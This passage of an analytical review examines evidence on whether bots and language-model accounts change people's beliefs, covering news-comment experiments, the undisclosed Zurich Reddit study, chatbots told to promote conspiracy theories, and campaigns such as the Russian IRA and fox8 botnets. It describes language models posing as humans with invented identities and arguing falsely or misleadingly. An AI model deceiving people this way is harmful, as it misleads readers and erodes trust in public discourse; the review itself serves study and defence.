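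Each judgment is either right or wrong, so when people are right between 50% and 70% of the time, the standard deviation is nearly 0.5. A d of about 0.25 therefore means that the bots lowered accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points, so people misjudged about one more story in eight.

If discernment scores follow a bell curve, the average person in either bot group did worse than about three-quarters of the control group. The values of d are larger for discernment than for accuracy partly because each person's discernment score combines about ten judgments, which reduces random variation, so the larger values don't mean that the bots harmed discernment more.

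These are large effects for a few comments. But accuracy and discernment both fall whether people believe false stories or reject true ones. Participants became less willing to share real news but no more willing to share fake news, which suggests that the bots may have led them to reject true stories more often than to believe false ones. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest rise in sharing fake news.

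The political results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The bots significantly reduced accuracy only when a story's leaning conflicted with the reader's own. Lu and colleagues suggest that in those cases the bots were telling readers what they wanted to hear. That explanation fits real stories, since a Democrat may be glad to hear that a true report favouring Republicans is fake, but it doesn't fit false stories favouring Republicans, which the bots would be telling the Democrat were true. The difference between readers is also uncertain, because in the formal test it was significant for replies (p = 0.041) but not for comments.

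People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking judged the news more accurately overall, but Lu and colleagues found no sign that the bots affected them less than other people.

### How much the bots themselves mattered

The control group saw three messages per story, and the bot groups saw six. Lu and colleagues had no group that saw three extra comments from people or from bots that told the truth. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4o was especially persuasive or whether any three extra comments on the wrong side would have had the same effect.

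The stories were also deliberately hard to judge. In a pilot study, people working alone mostly judged them correctly 50% to 70% of the time. People who are close to guessing have good reason to consider what others think, so the effect would probably be smaller for stories that readers already know something about. Participants also gave their judgments right after reading the comments, and nobody checked whether they still held the same views a week later.

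*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) avoids the problem of unequal numbers of messages. Participants rated how true a statement was, saw three other ratings with explanations, and then rated it again. In the control group all three ratings came from people, while in the other group one came from a bot that always gave the correct answer and tailored its explanation to the reader. The bot made beliefs more accurate, which shows that a single bot can influence beliefs without adding to the number of messages, and that this kind of influence can promote true beliefs as well as false ones.

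A much larger study used comments that looked like those of ordinary users, as a covert bot's would. Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, showed nine posts to each of 6,621 people in Britain, Italy and Germany. Some posts had no comments, and others had comments calling the post false. These comments made people less likely to believe the post, whether the news was false or true, and less willing to like or share it.

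The researchers found no evidence in any of the three countries that more likes or more critical comments had a stronger effect. In Britain, they compared comments that had at most 15 likes with comments that had 100 to 200. In the other two countries, they varied the number of critical comments. If this finding is right, an operator may need only one dismissive comment under a true story, and buying likes for it may be a waste of money.

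In *The Power of the Crowd*, a later book on these experiments, Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) conclude that people were reacting to what they had read most recently rather than weighing the comments carefully. This would help explain why extra support added so little. It also suggests the effect might not last, although a bot could keep posting new comments.

Together with Lu's experiment, this is fairly good evidence that bots could use comments to make people doubt true news. The evidence that comments can make people believe false news is much weaker. Stoeckel and colleagues tested comments that attacked a post, not comments that vouched for it. Lu's bots vouched for false stories and attacked true ones, but the main results combine the two.

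### Several days of covert posts

Real campaigns last longer than a survey. For *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns* (2025), Alister, Ransom and colleagues built a closed social network called Magpie Social and had Americans use it for at least half an hour a day for three days. In one group, participants talked only to one another. In two others, the researchers secretly ran six accounts that made 100 posts with standard left-wing or right-wing talking points. The researchers call these accounts trolls, but they behaved much like simple bots, since they posted text the researchers had written in advance and never replied to anyone.

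The 311 people who finished the study rated their agreement with 48 political statements before and after. The group with right-wing accounts ended up 1.32 points further right than the control group on a 100-point scale, after allowing for earlier views. The left-wing accounts had no detectable effect on opinions.

The covert posts may have had more influence on how people perceived other Americans' views. The group with right-wing accounts rated political agreement among Americans 4.6 points lower than the control group did. The estimate for the left-wing accounts was almost as large (4.3 points) but not quite statistically significant. People exposed to right-wing accounts also came to see themselves as further left relative to the rest of the country. Even if bots don't change people's own views, they could give people a false idea of what others think, which is the first step in the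 silence model.

The small shift in opinions is less certain than the statistics indicate. People within each group read and answered one another's posts, so the study in effect compared three groups rather than 311 independent people. One persuasive participant could have shifted a whole group's opinions. Each group also used the site in a different week of August or September 2024. The Democratic National Convention fell in that period, although Alister and colleagues say no major political event occurred during the study.

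The experiment measured opinions on subjects such as climate change and transgender rights, not belief in a particular false claim. It lasted three days and used varied talking points, so it is a poor guide to the effect of repeating one invented story for months, as a campaign might.

### Telling readers that an account is a bot

A comment persuades people partly because it seems to come from another person, so labelling the account as a bot should make the comment less persuasive. Lu and colleagues propose labelling comments written by software, but they didn't test the idea. The closest studies looked at how people treat openly automated accounts and text with an AI label.

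In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards for posts or comments, using one account that looked human and one that was plainly a bot. The bot introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". In each message, the researchers praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or said that the user had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing.

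Users were significantly less likely to write back to the bot than to the apparent human. Awards from either account didn't make people more active. Users who won the bot's lottery posted less than the control group, but this may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and didn't correct for them. The experiment suggests that a label discourages people from talking to a bot, but it didn't test whether they would disbelieve a labeled bot, since the messages contained no news and the researchers didn't ask about beliefs.

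AI labels on text have had mixed effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw a label saying that AI had generated the text. They rated it less accurate than the other half did, but the label had little other effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by almost ten percentage points whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the labels.

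These findings are compatible because a reader may trust a text less after learning that software wrote it and still find its argument convincing. A label might matter more for an invented fact than for an argument, because the reader has to take somebody's word for the fact.

A label could also backfire. Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people true and false posts about science, with and without a notice that AI had been involved. The notice made the true posts seem less credible and the false ones more credible. If this holds more widely, labelling would make people worse at telling true posts from false ones.

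People can also be influenced by an account they know is automated. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), fact-checking bots run by language models gave verdicts on headlines. Participants' trust in the headlines shifted significantly even when the verdicts were wrong. A bot that presents itself as a fact-checker might therefore mislead people without hiding that it is a bot.

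General warnings about fakery also have a downside. Lee, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Social Endorsement Cues and Manipulability Concerns*, prompted people to think about how easily others can manipulate likes and shares. Those people then found a political news post less credible, even when it displayed no likes or shares.

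## Experiments with accounts run by large language models

The bots in the early field experiments conversed poorly. One called James M. Titus answered people with stock phrases, and the text generator that Freitas and colleagues used often produced nonsense. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluently, mostly avoids these problems. It can word the same claim differently in every post, respond to the point a user has just made, tailor its reply to the user's earlier posts, and keep arguing for as long as the user does.

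Such conversations are also cheap. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent about five cents on computing for each political conversation between a chatbot and a member of the public. The most realistic test of whether such conversations change people's minds ended in a scandal.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

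r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion and other people argue against it. If an argument makes the original poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts there, which posted more than 1,500 comments written by language models. They told neither the users nor the moderators. The researchers have remained anonymous, and they described their results only in a short abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

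The researchers randomly assigned each post to get one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) were given only the post. For personalised replies, they were also given a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's history. The third kind was written by a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts and a model picked the best. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

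| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with personal information | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Models without it | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Model trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. They also found that the personalised replies did better than 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year.

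The comparison between the three kinds of reply is the most reliable because each post was randomly assigned one of them. Personal information made hardly any difference, as the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is far too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the fear that bots will persuade people by profiling them, though the guesses about the posters may have been poor.

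The comparison with people is weaker because people choose which posts to answer, and many of their comments are probably offhand remarks. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on because these were later deleted. If users tend to delete posts when the discussion goes badly, the remaining posts would make the bots look more successful than they were. About 70 of the 478 remaining comments won a delta. Even if none of the comments on deleted posts did, the rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure. The human figure also counts a delta anywhere in the discussion that followed a person's comment, which tends to raise it.

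The bots were probably better than the average commenter at winning deltas, but the result is less impressive because each of their comments was the best of 16 drafts.

### What a delta measures

A delta is better evidence of a changed mind than a like, but it is an imprecise measure. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes between posters who abandon their view, those who modify it, and those who merely concede that somebody made a good point. All three can award a delta. In an example from the Zurich abstract, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects in high demand gave one for a comment that pointed out factors the poster had ignored.

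The posters had also come to the forum to hear arguments against their views, and many would have awarded a delta to somebody anyway. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, reports that users awarded 11,643 deltas among about a million comments on the forum from 2013 to 2015. That is 1.1% of comments, but more than one delta for every two posts. A bot could therefore have won deltas that would otherwise have gone to a person.

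The researchers could have measured how many people reconsidered because of a bot by keeping the bots off a random quarter of the posts. If, for example, 40% of posters awarded a delta when a bot commented and 35% did when none commented, the bots would have changed the outcome for only 5% of posters, however many deltas they collected. The study had no such comparison group, so the bots' actual effect is unknown.

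Nobody surveyed the posters afterwards, so those who awarded a delta may have later returned to their old view. Most posts on the forum also state opinions, such as that all teachers should earn more, and persuading someone of an opinion is different from persuading them of a factual claim, such as that a candidate took a bribe.

### Why the researchers withdrew the study

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers did not contact the moderators until March 2025, and the moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The moderators listed some of the identities the accounts had used, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again.

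The researchers falsely stated, in their instructions to the model that profiled users, that those users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding.

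At first the university defended publication, saying the study gave important insights at minimal risk, though it formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit's chief legal officer then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

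The researchers withdrew the work over its ethics, and nobody had shown that the results were wrong. But one of the most quoted findings about AI persuasion now rests on a short abstract, with no full paper. The experiment may also have done harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were talking to people.

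The researchers reported that no user raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the accounts passed as human, because the forum's rules apparently discouraged such accusations. The moderators had to explain that users were free to discuss fake accounts under the announcement. Reddit's own systems were better at detecting the accounts. The company told Research Live that it had identified most of them before the disclosure, and the moderators listed only 13 that were still active. Reddit's lawyer said that the company hadn't known about the experiment, but software can flag an account as fake without revealing who runs it.

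### What the comments contained

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label all 1,532 comments and checked samples of the labels by hand.

In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. Nearly all of these claims must have been false, because software ran the accounts. About 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% to personal experience. About 93% disagreed with the poster or corrected something, while 73% also conceded a point or expressed some agreement. The comments often relied on vivid cases or stereotypes where statistics would have been more appropriate.

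Jaidka and Ahmed argue that this differs sharply from how people write on the forum, where earlier studies found no appeal to authority in most comments. Those studies looked at other discussions, so different topics may explain part of the difference. Some labels are also broader than they sound. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 46% of comments referred to the other person's identity, but one example qualified because it mentioned teenagers, so the figure doesn't show that the accounts tailored nearly half their comments to the reader.

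The analysis describes what the accounts wrote but doesn't establish which features persuaded people. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the comments that won deltas with those that didn't, and they didn't check how many of the comments' claims about the world were true. The release also doesn't show which model wrote a comment or whether that model had personal information about the poster. The false life stories may have persuaded people, or the same arguments may have worked just as well without them.

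### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can make people believe false claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the Moon landing was a hoax, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then had a written conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

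The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to make only accurate claims. In the fourth, they used four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
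|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These effects are large for a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, and the evidence for them is solid. With the first model, the two groups ended up almost 26 points apart, and because participants were randomly assigned, only the chatbot's instructions can explain that gap. Dividing the gap into a rise in one group and a fall in the other requires assuming that belief would otherwise have stayed the same, because there was no group without persuasion.

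On average, arguing for the truth had no clear advantage, but it more often produced big changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The fourth new model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations in which researchers had told it to promote them, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. The other three new models followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2's results show that developers can build models that resist this use, but a campaign would presumably choose a model that complies or remove the safeguards from one it can download.

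Making more false claims didn't clearly make the chatbots more persuasive. According to automated fact-checks, 89% of Gemini's claims for the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude raised belief more. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, even its most accurate conversations raised belief by about 11 points. A chatbot can mislead with true facts by leaving out context, and someone checking each claim separately would find little to correct.

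### How well the correction worked

After the chatbot argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the study. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level.

This is encouraging, but hardly anybody who believes a false story online gets a personal rebuttal of every claim within minutes. The experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled. The best available guide comes from Chen and colleagues, who had a chatbot argue for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Support rose by about 13 percentage points straight after the conversation, and about 5 points of that remained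 five weeks later. Changes in opinion about fees may fade at a different rate from belief in a conspiracy theory.

The participants in the conspiracy experiments were also unsure at the start, so people who already reject a theory might be much harder to convince. Participants who said they trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference.

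### What participants would post

In the experiment with the newer models, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it, but nobody published the posts.

When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 points with Gemini. None of these three increases was statistically significant.

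People came to believe the theories more but did not become much more willing to spread them. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can harm their reputation. It may also be that few participants would have posted against their theory to begin with, so that number had less room to fall than to rise. This matches the experiment with GPT-4o's comments under news stories, where the bots made people worse at judging the news but no more willing to share fake stories.

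If this holds on real platforms, people would pass on the false beliefs they get from bots less than the belief figures suggest. But the experiment had only about 160 people for each model and instruction, so it could have missed a modest rise in sharing. A rise of 9 points would also matter a lot to a campaign that reached many people.

### How people respond to a declared bot

The chatbot in the conspiracy experiments persuaded participants even though they all knew it was an AI. Chen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it claims to be human. In the immigration experiment, it told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a fellow human participant. The effect on opinions was the same, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a small difference. A possible flaw is that some participants may not have believed its claim to be human.

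The Reddit award experiment by Oda and colleagues instead measured whether people choose to engage with a bot at all. Users replied less often to a declared bot than to an apparent human. Both accounts gave the same one-dollar awards, and the researchers randomly assigned users to an account, so the difference in replies must have come from how the bot presented itself. Too few people replied to the bot for the researchers to compare reactions to its different messages.

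Neither account held a conversation or used a language model to write its messages, which were fixed texts of at most 100 characters. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, but it can't show how people would treat a declared bot that wrote well. The recipients were fairly inexperienced users on general-interest forums, and people in a heated political discussion might react more strongly.

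Together, the two experiments suggest that disclosing that an account is a bot reduces the number of people who talk to it but has little effect on how much it persuades those who do. Dishonest operators therefore have a reason to hide the automation. Labelling is also more useful than the survey results alone would suggest, provided that platforms can identify the accounts that need a label.

### From a paid conversation to a feed

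Most evidence on persuasion by language models comes from paid participants, who often have to keep talking to the chatbot, whereas someone looking at a feed can scroll past a bot's post in half a second. Participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) had to complete at least three exchanges, and those in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) at least five. Costello and colleagues let people stop after two messages, but had first removed inattentive respondents.

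To measure part of this gap, Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (less than 1%) wrote two or more. If the conversations had the same lasting effect as in the survey, about 5 percentage points, they would have changed the minds of roughly four of the 8,253 people.

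This was an openly political chatbot that people had to seek out. The news bots of Askari and colleagues instead replied to users' own posts. Such replies are harder to ignore, but users answered fewer than 1% of them. Those bots used the much weaker GPT-2, so a modern model would probably start more conversations, though how many more is unknown.

Even people who pay attention may respond less outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in their survey would remain if it ran on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. Under those assumptions, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for advertising. With the median answer, advertising would cost only about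 $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

The Zurich experiment was closer to ordinary social media use, because nobody paid the users and a single comment was often enough to win a delta. But the users had asked for a debate, unlike most people scrolling through a feed.

People who read a public conversation without joining in can also be persuaded. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of how well other users receive someone's contributions, so many people besides the original posters must have read the comments. These silent readers may be most of the people a bot influences, but nobody surveyed them.

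No field experiment from 2026 appears to have measured what people believed after accounts run by language models contacted them unprompted on a real platform. Such an experiment would settle the matter. The awards study was a field experiment, but it measured activity and replies. The conspiracy study measured belief only in conversations that the researchers had arranged.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains why such studies are rare. Outside researchers can seldom change what a large platform shows its users, and often can't find out what those users saw. The paper proposes using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and apps. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to see some machine-written posts over several months without knowing which ones, add false claims to the feeds of a random half,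 and survey everyone later. This would show how many people scrolled past the false claims and how many believed them, without deceiving anyone who hadn't agreed to it. However, volunteers would be more alert than ordinary users, and the researchers would have to correct the false claims at the end.

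## Who saw real influence campaigns and whether opinions changed

Researchers can't randomly choose which voters see a government's propaganda, so they have to work out afterwards who saw a campaign and whether those people changed their views more than everyone else did. For many campaigns, the platforms and governments that uncover them report only how many accounts took part.

The best-measured campaign is the one that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter before the 2016 US election. For this campaign, researchers have come closer than for any other to linking what voters saw to how they voted. It is an imperfect guide to bots because most of its accounts were troll accounts run by paid writers.

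### Who saw the Russian posts

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts sent in the eight months before the election by accounts these people followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign campaigns. Their figures count posts that a person could have seen, because they had no record of what anyone looked at.

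About 63% of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feed. If the same share held for all American Twitter users, that would be roughly 32 million people. Facebook estimated the figure for its platform at 126 million over two years.

These totals are misleading because most people had very few Russian posts in their feeds. The most exposed 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. Based on the published totals, those 15 people averaged about 30,000 Russian posts each over the eight months, or well over 100 a day. The least exposed 90% of respondents averaged about ten each over the whole period.

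People also had much more political material from other sources in their feeds. The daily averages below are for the last month of the campaign, when the Russian accounts were most active.

| Source of the posts | Average posts per person per day | Share of exposures among the top 1% of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | 4 | 70% |
| US politicians and candidates | 35 | 37% |
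| National news media | 106 | 24% |

A few heavy recipients again raise the average to four a day. In a typical week of that month, more than half of the respondents had no Russian posts in their feeds.

Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Researchers and government investigators generally agree that the campaign was meant to help Donald Trump, so its posts mostly went to people who already supported him. The share who did not already agree, which is part of the rough formula for the number of people changed, was therefore small.

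By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposures to posts from the Russian accounts came from retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed, which fits the evidence on human spreaders. The top 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the posts that reached the respondents' feeds, so the number of accounts in a campaign is a poor guide to its reach.

### Whether their views changed

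Respondents placed themselves, Trump and Hillary Clinton on a scale from 0 to 100 for each of eight policy issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. Eady and colleagues measured polarisation by the distance between respondents' placements of the two candidates. This measures how divided respondents thought the candidates were, rather than how divided the voters were.

The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more between April and the election. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in policy views, general ideology or perceived polarisation. Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither pointed to greater polarisation.

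The results for voting were similar. The researchers estimated that the exposure had reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase.

Eady and colleagues compare this estimate with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, but the estimate covers only Twitter users. If the true effect was at the top of the interval, 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Clinton to Trump. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so this would be about 0.16% of voters. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the margin would change by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan (0.23 points) but less than half his margin in Wisconsin, and winning Michigan too would not have given Clinton the presidency.

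This calculation assumes that Twitter users were as common among voters as among all adults, that the effect was the same in every state, and that the posts influenced nobody outside Twitter. It covers only the Twitter accounts, so it can't show that Russian interference as a whole made no difference. The Russian effort also included Facebook posts and, according to US investigators, the hacking and release of Democratic emails.

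### What the study could have missed

A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, depends on how many people take part and how much their exposure varies. In the sample of 1,496 people, about 150 accounted for nearly all the exposure, and 15 for most of it. If the posts had changed the vote of one heavy recipient in twenty, the expected number of changed votes among those 15 would have been less than one.

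The researchers tried to address this with equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect larger than a chosen size, rather than whether the effect differs from zero as in an ordinary test. They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation.

This result rules out a large effect, but political messages rarely have large effects. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted political advertisements shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. Their own tests could rule out only effects more than roughly twenty times that size. The study is good evidence that the Russian posts did not transform people's views, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect.

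Exposure was not random either. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes the effect of fixed traits, such as age or upbringing, but not of things that changed during the campaign. Someone who was warming to Trump that summer might have started following accounts that retweeted Russian posts. This would have made the posts look more effective than they were, yet the researchers still found no link. But strong Republicans had little room to move further towards Trump, so the same posts might have had more effect on undecided voters if they had seen them.

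The study also didn't measure belief in any particular false story. A respondent could have come to believe an invented scandal about Clinton without changing their answers about tariffs or immigration. The voting results partly address this, since a scandal that mattered to people should have affected their vote, but a Republican who believed it would probably have voted for Trump anyway.

People wrote many of the posts, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of automation. But even paid writers had no measurable effect, which makes it harder to argue that the cruder bots of 2016 changed many votes.

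### A second study, a year later

Christopher Bail and other researchers reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 study, which used surveys to compare American Twitter users who had interacted with the Internet Research Agency's accounts in late 2017 with those who hadn't. They found no evidence that the interactions had substantially affected six political attitudes and behaviours, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. They suggested that the campaign had failed to change people because it mostly reached users who were already polarised.

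This study is less informative about the election. According to Eady and colleagues, its data cover one month, a year after the vote, when Twitter had already removed many of the Russian accounts. It also measured interactions, which are rarer than exposure. But its weaknesses differ from those of the 2016 study, so their agreement adds some support to the findings.

The evidence is mixed. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* also describes a working paper which found that users changed how often they tweeted, and the mood of their tweets, after automated Russian accounts contacted them. The working paper presents this as a correlation, and an argument with a stranger could easily make someone tweet more angrily for a while without changing their opinions.

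The campaign may also have had an effect that neither survey was designed to find. Eady and colleagues suggest that its largest success may have been convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result. If so, news reports about the accounts had more effect than the accounts' posts.

### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, one of the first networks of language-model bots that researchers documented. Yang and Menczer found it on Twitter because its operators made a mistake.

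The bots sometimes posted ChatGPT's refusals, which often contain a stock phrase such as "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found it in posts by 9,112 accounts. Most of these were probably people quoting ChatGPT, judging by a sample of 100 that the researchers read. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which had a name very similar to a real news outlet's. The researchers collected the 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to any of the three.

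The accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrencies. They followed, retweeted and replied to one another. On average a bot had 74 followers, about 14 of them other bots in the network. That leaves about 60 outside followers per bot, or fewer than 70,000 for the whole network even if no two bots shared a follower. Many of those followers may have been abandoned accounts or bots from other networks.

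More than a third of the bots' tweets were replies, which people could see without following them, so the bots could have reached more people than they had followers. But there is no sign that they had a large audience. Yang and Menczer studied how the accounts behaved, but not whether anyone believed them. Fox8 would also be a poor test of political persuasion because the bots were mainly selling cryptocurrency.

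It is also an unusual sample, because this search wouldn't have found the network if its operator had been careful enough to filter out the refusals before posting. Programs for recognising machine-written text couldn't reliably tell the bots' tweets from human ones. More competent botnets may have had larger audiences without anybody noticing, although this isn't evidence that they did.

### The 968 accounts in the US Justice Department's case

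In July 2024, US authorities announced that they had disrupted a Russian network of 968 accounts on X. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the state broadcaster RT developed the system behind the accounts and Russia's security service, the FSB, operated it. The system used AI to create false profiles, often of supposed Americans, which the operators used to promote messages supporting Russian government aims. X suspended the accounts that were still active.

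The case is strong evidence about who ran the accounts, which outsiders can seldom establish, but it doesn't show that the accounts persuaded anyone. The US Department of Justice counted the accounts but not the people who read their posts, and investigators can seize a domain or search an account without showing that anybody believed the posts.

A network of 968 accounts could have an audience of almost any size. If each account had 70 real followers, the network could have reached at most about 68,000 people directly. If one account had gained 500,000 followers, it alone would have mattered more than all the others combined. This is a realistic concern because the Internet Research Agency's accounts were extremely unequal.

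### X's removal of 200,000 accounts

The largest of these networks, by number of accounts, seems to have had almost no audience for its best-known posts, which opposed AI data centres in the United States. On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted against the data centres. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, calls this X's first public takedown in years.

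OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who generated criticism of American data centres and posed as Americans on several platforms. But Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence campaigns, told Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that his group had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort about data centres and hadn't found much.

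X published screenshots but named no accounts and gave no figures for reach. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that the company also hadn't explained what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, although its own headline referred to "thousands of followers". The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) went further, presenting the campaign as a cause of the opposition.

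Linvill then searched for an obscure hashtag that was visible in one of the screenshots, using an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports what he found:

- The hashtag appeared in 90 posts, all from January.
- Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.
- At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement whatsoever.

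Linvill concluded that "No real humans saw these posts about data centers." Zero engagement doesn't prove this, because people scroll past posts without reacting. He also found only some of the 200 accounts, and the rest may have done better. But an account that X suspends after two or three posts has little time to gain followers, so he is probably close to right about the accounts he found.

Many of the posts weren't obviously disinformation. Several linked to local news about a real electricity auction, and others were cartoons about rich data centre operators and families with high bills. The deception was mainly about who was posting, so a reader who found the posts convincing might have ended up believing something true.

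X's announcement had 3.2 million views within a few days, so far more people heard that Chinese bots were stirring up opposition to data centres than could have seen the bots' posts on the subject. People who support data centres may now assume that their opponents are bots or have been fooled by China. Eady and colleagues suggested that this kind of indirect effect was possible in 2016.

### Romania's annulled election

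In Romania, a covert campaign contributed to the cancellation of a national election. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom few polls had shown as a serious contender, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence reports on Georgescu's TikTok campaign. They described about 25,000 accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote, including nearly 800 that were created in 2016 and had done little since. They also described payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December.

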